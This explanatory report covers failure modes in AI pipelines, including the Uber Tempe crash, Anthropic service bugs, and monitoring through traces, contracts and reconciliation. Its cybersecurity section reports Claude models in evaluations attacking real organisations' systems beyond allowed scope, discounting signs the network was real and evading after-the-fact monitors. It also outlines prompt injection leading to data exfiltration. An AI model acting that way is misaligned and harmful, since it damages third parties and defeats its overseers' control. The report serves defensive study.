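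| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

No two arrangements differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons, so their ranking could change in a larger test. No arrangement beat the market's own prices, which scored 0.152.

Agents that read one another's answers before voting no longer vote independently, and the other case studies suggest how such discussion can make their errors coincide. On a question about the oil price, the pipeline gave 85% to the outcome that occurred and the independent forecasts averaged 58%, but the debating agents settled on 12%. On a question about an actress who was later nominated for an award, four arrangements put the chance of nomination between 83% and 87%, but the agents that had to agree started from varied estimates and converged on 35%.

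### Can voting make a pipeline reliable?

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose splitting a task into small actions, giving each action to several models and taking the majority answer. If n models (an odd number) are each wrong with probability p, independently, the probability that most of them are wrong is

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

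where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. With p = 5%, a vote of five models is wrong 0.116% of the time. For 13 models, Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing.

The paper presents these error rates as results from three business uses, including invoice checking, but its appendix explains that they follow directly from the formula. They are therefore predictions, and measuring such low rates reliably would take millions of actions. The formula gives about 1.0 error per million actions for 13 models, while 3.4 is the limit the standard allows.

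The system doesn't always consult 13 models, either. It starts with five and adds more only if no answer has at least 60% of the votes. Three wrong votes out of five meet that threshold, so the system wouldn't consult the extra models that might correct them. Elsewhere the paper treats a 3–2 vote as contested. Even under that stricter rule, four or five of the first five models would be wrong about 30 times in a million, nearly nine times the claimed rate.

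The assumption of independence makes a much larger difference. Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors, in which all the models share one outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent:

P = (1 − ρ) × P(n, p) + ρ × p.

They report a correlation of 0.08 between models from different families. With p = 5%, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. That is far fewer than the 50,000 from a single model, but more than 1,000 times the claimed 3.4. As with the two checkers, adding models cannot remove the shared part. They report a correlation of 0.18 between repeated answers from one model, even with more random sampling, and the same formula then gives about 9,000 errors per million. These figures are rough because the true rate depends on how errors cluster across the whole group as well as between pairs.

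The paper nevertheless concludes that the method can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake that makes the formula for the tolerable correlation give one minus the right answer. Solving the equation above for 13 models gives a limit of about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the models share.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) provides better evidence for splitting and voting. Its system, MAKER, gave each model call a single step of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and corrected errors at each step. It also discarded answers whose structure suggested a higher risk of error, especially of errors that several calls might share. A system needs an error rate below about 0.7 per million steps to have even a 50% chance of finishing a million steps without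 a mistake, so finishing the task is strong evidence that the method worked.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well because every step has a definite right answer, and a short description gives the model everything it needs to find it. In the mathematics pipelines that Bu and colleagues tested, splitting the work lost information between stages. If the first stage leaves out a quantity, five models voting at the second stage will all lack it.

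The same problem would limit voting in the invoice pipeline. Thirteen models reading one smudged scan all rely on the same evidence. Comparing the amount with the purchase order, which the company wrote before the invoice arrived, would catch a misread digit even if every model had made the same mistake.

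## What went wrong in documented incidents?

The invoice pipeline is invented, but similar faults have occurred in real systems. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 after several faults combined. In 2025, three overlapping bugs made an AI company's models give worse answers for weeks. In 2026, models that were supposed to be practising on a simulated network attacked real networks.

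### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

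The driving system was a pipeline. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected objects. Software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" and predicted its path. A planner then steered and braked to avoid those paths. Outside this pipeline, the car had Volvo's own emergency braking and a person in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

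The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history. It gave an object classified as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path |
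|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
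| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Most of these predictions would be sensible for a newly detected object. A vehicle in the next lane, for example, usually continues along it. But the woman was walking steadily across the road, and the software could not use that fact because it kept discarding the record of where she had been.

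The software never classified her as a pedestrian. That classification would have helped only if it had lasted, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk and could predict a crossing only from their observed movement.

The planner generated a path around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact the car could no longer steer around her. The software then suppressed braking for one second, as it did whenever avoiding a collision needed harder or more sudden braking than its limits allowed. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to confirm the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned only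 a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second delay began. Police estimated that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so braking then would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at low speed.

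However, Uber's system could not brake like that. It limited braking to 7 m/s² and increases in braking to 5 m/s³, so it needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Removing the delay but keeping these limits would have slowed the car somewhat but not prevented the collision.

Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The companies dealt with this interaction fault by disabling Volvo's system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other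 three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

The operator was the last protection. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown how attentive its operators were.

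The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and Volvo's simulation suggests that the factory braking would probably have done the same. Keeping the tracking history would probably have helped too, since the radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The crash therefore looks like a joint failure that would not have happened without the combination of bad predictions, no factory braking and an inattentive operator. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times by then, so a lot of apparently good evidence of safety can build up before the conditions for a failure coincide.

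The nearest equivalent of a boundary filter in a car would check the sensor data coming in and the steering and braking commands going out. The data showed an ordinary road at night, and the commands kept the car in its lane just under the 45 mph limit. The filter would have found a problem only if it had recognised the pedestrian independently, much as Volvo's system did with its own radar and camera. Another possibility was a check inside the pipeline, such as an alarm when an object moves after the software has repeatedly predicted that it will stay still.

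The collision revealed the faults, and investigators reconstructed them from recorded data. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it. The company also made Volvo's braking system available and put a second operator back in the car.

### Three bugs that overlapped

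In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models. These systems include the servers, a router that sends each request to one of them, and the code that chooses each token of an answer. A compiler translates that code for the chips, in this case Google's TPUs.

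| Bug | Effect | When | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong server | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 5 August, with the main fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Tokens that didn't fit the context sometimes got a high probability | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Missing token | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | From 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

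The first bug did limited damage until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing, which shares requests among servers, sent many more of them to the wrong servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted during the incident. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

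The second bug was easier to recognise. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third is a good example of masking. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the code sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they believed was the underlying cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. As in the invoice pipeline with three offsetting faults, the system got worse right after a sensible repair. The bug was also hard to study, because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

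Each of these three bugs could make answers worse by itself, and their overlap mainly made them harder to diagnose. The symptoms differed between platforms and appeared at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not at first connect them with the load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

The list of bugs changed as engineers learned more. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, summarised the company's status notices on 9 September. The notices treated a 56.5-hour problem with two Opus models as a separate, earlier incident, and described another bug as affecting both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. The later postmortem attributes the Opus problem and some of the Sonnet trouble to a single bug, the corrupted-output one, and reports that engineers never managed to reproduce the missing-token bug on Sonnet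 4.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first, but these did not detect the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and because the evaluations were noisy. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and all of those answers are wrong, the score falls by less than one point, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made the bugs harder to find.

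A boundary filter could have caught the stray Thai characters, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters before it releases changes. The same filter would probably have passed a misrouted answer, which might be only a slightly worse piece of code. User complaints revealed these problems. A trace that recorded each request's length and the type of server that handled it would have made the routing bug much easier to find.

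### The same company, seven months later

A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the coding tool.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
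- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. In combination with other changes to the prompt, this reduced the quality of the code, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

The reasoning bug was an interaction fault involving the tool's handling of history, the service behind it and the model's reasoning. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole product all missed it. Because the bug removed old reasoning, requests no longer matched text the service had saved for reuse. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, which had looked like a separate problem. Staff had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions.

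The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later investigated with a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop for two models.

On 14 April, Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. By then, Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the second, but had not yet made the third. An engineer who looked for the cause only in faults active that day would have found none of the three.

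Both postmortems are Anthropic's own accounts, and outsiders cannot check figures such as the 16%. They are also unusually detailed, and another company may have had just as many bugs of this kind without publishing anything about them.

### Tests that reached the real internet

Capture-the-flag tests measure a model's cybersecurity skill by having it find hidden information on a simulated network. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six test runs. By the time it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* on 9 September, the company had found a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs.

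The components were Anthropic's prompt, a test environment built by an outside company called Irregular, the environment's network connection, and the model. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, as is standard in these tests, to measure what the models could do.

The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. In one scenario, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. The models found and attacked real systems in runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and nobody was monitoring the logs closely enough to stop them.

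A shared supplier, Irregular, was a common cause of the problem at more than one laboratory. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models Irregular tested. Willison (2026) quotes a disclosure, separate from Anthropic's, that describes the same kind of misconfiguration and another fictional target whose name matched a real domain.

### Did the models know?

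In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matched what people intended). The models had received false information, which Anthropic thought they had arguably been reasonable to believe. In September, the company still considered the misconfiguration the immediate cause, but it now judged that the models had also behaved wrongly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real ("biased reasoning") and pursuing the task despite possible harm ("recklessness").

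The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, whose conduct worried Anthropic most. Researchers showed the tool results from the incident one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also restarted the run from just before the model committed to a harmful plan and added clues that the internet was real. The share of responses acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its test environment about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the connection was live stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of the reruns.

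Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch worked better when the reminder was recent. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model's earlier actions gave it a kind of momentum.

Other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model first decided it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack in reruns. Language models graded most of these experiments, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

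### Which faults were necessary?

Anthropic believes these incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

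The model mattered too. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often the models would do so in ordinary tests, because the simulation software was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right, this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Still, the gap between models suggests that a better-behaved model might have avoided some of the harm even with the same misconfiguration.

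Anthropic found that its cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents almost immediately, because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would presumably have blocked a correctly isolated test for the same reason. In both cases, the prompt stated that there was no internet access, so a filter that read only the prompt could not distinguish a safe test from a dangerous one. Checking the network connection before the test could have distinguished them.

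When Anthropic later tested monitors that read the whole run on the records, the results were mixed. Its newest monitors, built to detect attempts to leave a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably. A classifier that judges each proposed action would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Another monitor, which reviews runs after they finish, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and results, the share rose to about 50%. Confident closing messages similarly misled the judges in Advani's study of false success.

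On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its records two days later, and it found the three incidents the next day. By 30 July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The first search missed the January incident, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

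### Frequency and hindsight

These cases are good evidence that faults combine in these ways in real systems, but three selected cases can't establish how often this happens. They came to light because somebody died, complained or investigated, so they exclude failures that nobody noticed.

Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Many of the other runs may have had no internet access, so this is not the rate at which models with access misbehave. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, dates its entry on these incidents 30 July 2026, the day they were disclosed, although one happened in January. Counting entries by month would therefore partly measure when companies disclose incidents.

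Hindsight makes causes look more obvious than they were. Readers of the Tempe timeline know that the object was a woman crossing the road, so the changing classifications look like a clear warning. To judge whether an alarm based on those changes would have been useful, an engineer would need to know how often classifications also changed on uneventful drives. If they changed every few minutes, the alarm would have been useless.

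Investigators also have to choose which cause to put first. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It named the discarded tracking history and disabled braking only elsewhere in its findings. An engineer redesigning the car might well begin with those two faults, because a company can change software more reliably than it can keep a person attentive through hours of uneventful driving.

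Relying on early accounts is particularly risky. Connecticut Public (2018) reported preliminary findings on the Tempe crash, including the operator's statement that she had been monitoring the driving system's screen and that neither of her phones was in use. Phone records later showed that she had been streaming. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents within six weeks, after it stopped relying on what the models had written about their beliefs. The company had an interest in the first explanation, which put less responsibility on its models, but it also made the correction itself.

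The causes of an incident can also date back to training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible, and released the version without them. It is now fairly confident that this was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse. At the time, tests had shown only a small difference between the two versions, within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees had found the released version much more useful.

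## What does system-level monitoring observe, and how does it raise an alarm?

System-level monitoring checks prompts and responses, but also relations between components, effects on the outside world and patterns across runs. It needs a record of what happened inside the pipeline. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because the car had recorded each change in classification and predicted path. An AI pipeline keeps such a record only if its developers set one up.

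### How a trace links the steps of a run

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a trace as a tree of spans, each covering one piece of work, such as a call to a tool. A span has a name, start and end times, a status, its own ID, the ID of the trace, and the ID of its parent, the larger piece of work it belongs to. The root span covers the whole run and has no parent. Developers can add other details, called attributes, such as an invoice number.

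With both faults, the trace of invoice 4471 might look like this.

| Span | Parent | Duration | Status | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | None | 36 seconds | Unset | |
| Extractor | Orchestrator | 3 seconds | Unset | 125,000 |
| Checker | Orchestrator | 30 seconds | Error: timeout | 125,000 |
| Payment tool | Orchestrator | 1 second | Unset | 125,000 |
| Reporting model | Orchestrator | 2 seconds | Unset | |

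The statuses don't reliably show what went wrong. The payment tool sent 100 times too much, but its status is "Unset", the default, which means that the work finished without an error. Fault B (treating a timeout as approval) can still be found because the checker timed out before the payment and no answer from it appears anywhere. Finding fault A (returning cents instead of euros) also requires knowing that the invoice was for 1,250 euros.

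The trace ID has to travel with the data. *Trace Context* (2021), from the web standards body W3C, defines a short header that carries the ID with each request. A component that receives the header keeps the trace ID, normally replaces the parent's ID with its own, and passes the header on. Spans from different machines, and even different companies, can then join the same tree.

Some relations span more than one trace. If a manager approves an invoice a day later, the payment may belong to a new trace, and OpenTelemetry lets developers link the two. The supplier who splits a 36,000-euro bill into four invoices would produce four unlinked traces, so a check on the total would need the supplier's number as an attribute in all four.

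### Common names for AI steps

Two teams using OpenTelemetry can record the same kind of model call under different names, so a search for one name would miss the other team's calls. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI provide shared names, such as `invoke_agent` for an agent run, `chat` for a model call and `execute_tool` for a tool call. They also define fields for the model's name, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped writing.

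Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that these conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026, but still had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. Names may therefore still change, which could break dashboards built on the old ones. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives nearly all the AI fields the same status. The general field for the type of error is already stable and has "timeout" as an example value, so developers can use it to record the symptom of fault B.

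Somebody has to implement the convention for each AI framework. This involves finding the right places to add the recording code, matching the framework's operations to the convention's shared names, and updating the code when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Blog* (2026) was still describing this work in November.

By default, the recording also leaves out prompts and tool-call arguments because they may contain sensitive data, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. With these settings, the trace of invoice 4471 would show the timeout but not the 125,000 euros, so it could reveal fault B but not fault A. Recording all content would solve this but also store the supplier's bank details in a second place. A better choice for this pipeline is to record only the invoice number, amount and currency as attributes.

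### What a trace leaves out

A span for a payment records what the payment tool sent and what the bank replied, but not whether the money arrived, which the company has to find out from the bank. A trace also misses actions taken through software that isn't set up to record them, such as an old script that can still send transfers.

Components run by other companies create a similar gap. A caller can mark a request as one it is recording, but W3C treats this mark as a recommendation, so the receiving company may not record the request if it distrusts the caller or has too much traffic. Even if it does record the request, it may keep the spans to itself, as the outside service in Neumann and Singh's mental-health example might.

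Busy systems often keep only some traces, because recording everything is expensive. If each of the five components in the invoice pipeline independently recorded one request in ten, only one run in 100,000 would have a complete trace. If the orchestrator decided for all five, one run in ten would have a complete trace. Some systems wait until a run has finished and keep its trace only if the run was slow or ended in an error. They would probably keep the trace of the run with the 30-second timeout, but discard the one for the 80-euro invoice that the company paid as 8,000, because that run was quick and reported no errors.

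According to OpenTelemetry, an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A company that sees no failed payments should therefore check that it is still receiving records of successful ones.

### Contracts at the connections

The contracts between components described earlier become a form of monitoring when software tests them during every run. A developer can test both the format of a message and its meaning. A format test alone would miss the cents error, because a rule that the amount must be a positive number accepts both 1,250 and 125,000.

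Requiring a unit helps if the extractor labels its output correctly. If it returns "125,000 cents", the checker can reject or convert the amount. But if someone changed the number to cents and left the label as "EUR", the amount still passes the contract. A stronger test compares the amount with something the extractor did not produce, such as the purchase order or the text of the invoice. This test can still miss the error if the code removes punctuation before comparing, because "1,250.00" on the invoice becomes 125000, which matches the wrong amount.

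A contract on the order of events would catch fault B. The payment tool would accept an instruction only if it came with the checker's answer or a manager's approval for the same invoice and amount. A timeout produces neither, so the tool would refuse to pay. Both tests can run before any money moves. The second test would not catch fault A on the 80-euro invoice, because the checker did approve 8,000 euros.

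### A table 260 times too long

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes an IBM system that puts checks like these between steps that process tables of data. Language models plan the steps and write their code. Each step has a contract that lists the columns it needs, the types and ranges of values allowed, and whether the number of rows should rise, fall or stay the same. The system tries the code on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, before running it on all the data.

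In one test, the system had to average an index of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, using three files with 8,760 hourly readings each. The files had no column names, so the code used the first row of data as the names. It then joined the tables on the wrong columns. A join pairs rows that have the same value in a chosen column, such as the date and time. If that column has the same value in every row of both tables, each row in one table matches every row in the other, and joining two tables of 100 rows produces one of 10,000.

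The joined table was 260 times too long, but it was a valid table with plausible columns, and the code raised no error. A separate monitor caught the problem on the 100-row sample, using fixed rules that compare each step's output with thresholds.

| Measure | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Rows gained | 500% | None |
| Rise in the share of missing values | 20 points | None |
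| Revisions of the code | 2 | 4 |
| Running time | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Cost, as a share of the budget | 80% | 100% |

The growth in rows was far above the warning level, and missing values in the join column had risen by 45 points. Another set of rules classified the problem as a faulty merge and suggested a cause. The planning component then had the step rewritten to handle files without column names, and the new code passed.

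The monitor can return one of five verdicts: continue, warn, pause, abort or retry. The rule for row growth has only a warning level, so it would not have stopped the run on its own. It helped because another part of the system acted on the warning.

Khurana set the thresholds using 30 development tasks from six fields. The 30% threshold for row loss was a compromise between catching filters that silently discard data and avoiding false alarms about steps that are supposed to shrink a table. When a step lost 90% of its rows, later steps in the development tasks always gave wrong answers. The thresholds may need to change in other fields, and sometimes between steps of the same task. For example, averaging 8,760 readings correctly reduces 8,760 rows to one, a loss of more than 99.9%. A good rule therefore has to account for each step's purpose, which the contract's entry on row counts could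 provide.

Khurana also argues that no language model looking at its own output would notice the oversized table. That is too strong, since a model with both row counts could easily compare them. The better argument for a fixed rule is that it makes the comparison every time and does not depend on the model that wrote the faulty code.

Counting rows would catch neither fault in the invoice pipeline, because one invoice still produces one payment. A limit on the ratio of the amount paid to the amount on the purchase order would catch fault A, where the ratio is 100. If the limit were as loose as five, the rule would miss a payment of 1,520 euros for an invoice of 1,250.

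### Comparing totals at both ends

Accountants have long found errors by comparing two records of the same events, a practice called reconciliation. In the invoice pipeline, software could compare the invoices received each day with the payments on the bank statement. Suppose 40 invoices total 60,000 euros and the bank statement shows payments of 183,750 euros. The difference of 123,750 euros is the overpayment on invoice 4471.

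The two records must be independent. If the program takes "amount invoiced" from the extractor, it will compare 125,000 with 125,000 and find no problem. Comparing each invoice with its own payment is also safer than comparing totals, because an overpayment to one supplier can cancel an underpayment to another.

When only fault B occurs, the amounts agree, but the company can still find the fault by comparing the number of payments with the number of approvals from the checker and managers. If there were 40 payments and 39 approvals, someone should investigate the difference.

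Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested a reconciliation check on an AI system for auditing company accounts. The check compared the number of documents expected with the number processed, and it raised an alarm in all 220 runs because the first number was 20 and the second was ten. There were only ten documents, but the test software had also counted ten hidden files that Apple's operating system creates. Reconciliation can show that one of two records is wrong, but someone still has to find out which.

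### Comparing one run with the others

Statistics across runs can reveal an odd result without anyone knowing the right answer. For some measure x, such as the amount paid, Boston and colleagues give each run r the score

z = (xᵣ − m) / s,

where m is the mean of all the other runs and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. They flag most measures at a score of 2.0, which about 2.3% of values exceed in a normal distribution. For times, which are sometimes very long even when nothing is wrong, they use 3.0.

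Leaving run r out of its own comparison makes a large difference. Suppose the company has paid a supplier 1,100, 1,180, 1,250, 1,320 and 1,400 euros, and now pays 125,000. The first five payments have a mean of 1,250 and a standard deviation of about 117, so the new one scores more than 1,000. Including the new payment in the calculation would raise both the mean and the standard deviation, and its score would be only 2.04. With six values, no payment could score higher, however large.

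Boston and colleagues also compare the documents within each run, usually about ten, without leaving out the document being scored. With ten values, the highest possible score is 9/√10, or about 2.85. One of their checks on times within a run needed a score of 3.0 to raise an alarm, which may be why it raised none in 220 runs.

Each score also needs a rule for whether high values, low values, or both raise an alarm. Boston and colleagues flag quality only when it is unusually low, and time or money spent only when it is unusually high. A payment, however, can be wrong because it is too high or too low.

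A score on the amount would catch fault A just after someone changed the extractor, while the other payments are still correct. If the extractor had returned cents from the start, every payment would be 100 times too large and none would stand out. The amount would never reveal fault B, but the checker's running time would, because 30 seconds is unusual for a few lines of code. The pipeline could use either score to hold up a payment if it calculated the score before sending the payment. Boston and colleagues' monitors run only after the system has finished and don't block anything.

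*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) monitors whole runs, logging when each agent starts and finishes and every model and tool call in between. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records of normal runs and then reconstruct them. If the autoencoder reconstructs a new run badly, that run probably differs from the normal ones, and the system raises an alarm. One version uses times, token counts and tool use, another uses the text the models write, and a third combines the two.

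This can detect kinds of failure that nobody has listed, but only if they look unusual. A run that pays 8,000 euros for an 80-euro invoice might look like any other. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that the system was not built mainly to detect missing or incorrect verification, which it may catch only through side effects such as a delay. Fault B causes such a delay, but if the orchestrator skipped the checker without waiting, the run would be quick and an alarm less likely.

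### Invoices with known answers

A company can also test the live pipeline with cases whose answers it already knows. It might create a fictional supplier, upload an invoice for 1,250 euros and confirm that exactly 1,250 euros reaches an account it owns. If it runs this test after every change to the extractor, it will find the cents error before paying a real supplier. A daily test would find the error within a day, but by then the company might have overpaid several suppliers.

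An ordinary test invoice would not reveal fault B, because the checker normally responds in time. Testers would have to delay the checker and check that the pipeline does not pay, which they would only do if they had thought of timeouts in advance.

To test their audit system, Boston and colleagues made 100 sets of documents, each containing exactly one error. The errors covered five types, such as mismatched totals and impossible dates, at four levels of difficulty. Using one error per set makes a missed error easy to identify, but it does not test for failures that require two faults.

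Test cases must follow the same route as real ones. If the payment tool has separate code for test suppliers, tests could pass even though the code for real suppliers is wrong. Test payments also have to stay out of the company's accounts and the pipeline's memory, or they may distort the statistics on later runs. Submitting a test invoice each morning also lets the company notice if its monitoring has stopped, because no record of the invoice will appear.

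### Rules about where data may go

Some combinations of data and actions are dangerous even if each part is allowed on its own. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or other material an agent reads, and the agent may follow them. If the agent can also read private data and send messages out, the instructions could make it send that data to the attacker. An information-flow rule prevents this by blocking any action that combines untrusted content, private data and an outgoing channel.

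To apply such a rule, software attaches labels to data and passes them between components. An invoice from outside gets the label "untrusted", and the file of bank details gets "private". When a model reads both, its output gets both labels, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced it. Before the pipeline sends an email, ordinary code checks the email's labels and blocks it if it has both. The pipeline must also store the labels with anything it saves to memory, because otherwise a later run could send out private data that has lost its labels.

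Applied strictly, the rule would stop every payment in the invoice pipeline, because each one uses an outside invoice, private bank details and a connection to the bank. The company would need an exception, such as allowing a transfer if the account number comes from its own list of checked suppliers, not the invoice. That would protect against an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay someone else.

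This rule catches neither fault A nor fault B, because the wrong amount goes to the right supplier by a permitted route. Labels could catch fault B if the checker added an "approved" label and the payment tool required it. That requirement would be another form of the contract on the order of events.

### Models that read the whole trace

A language model can also read a complete trace and judge whether the run was correct. This is useful for checks that are hard to write as code, such as whether an agent followed the intent of an instruction. In *LumiMAS*, one model classifies each flagged run as a specific type of fault or as harmless, which can remove some false alarms. A second model then tries to identify the agent where the problem began.

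Given the invoice and the amounts, a judge would have a good chance of noticing that 1,250 had become 125,000, but with OpenTelemetry's default settings it would not have the amounts. To recognise fault B, it would need both the company's approval rule and the record of the timeout. More information does not guarantee a good judgement. Advani's judges had the tool results but still often accepted a confident closing message.

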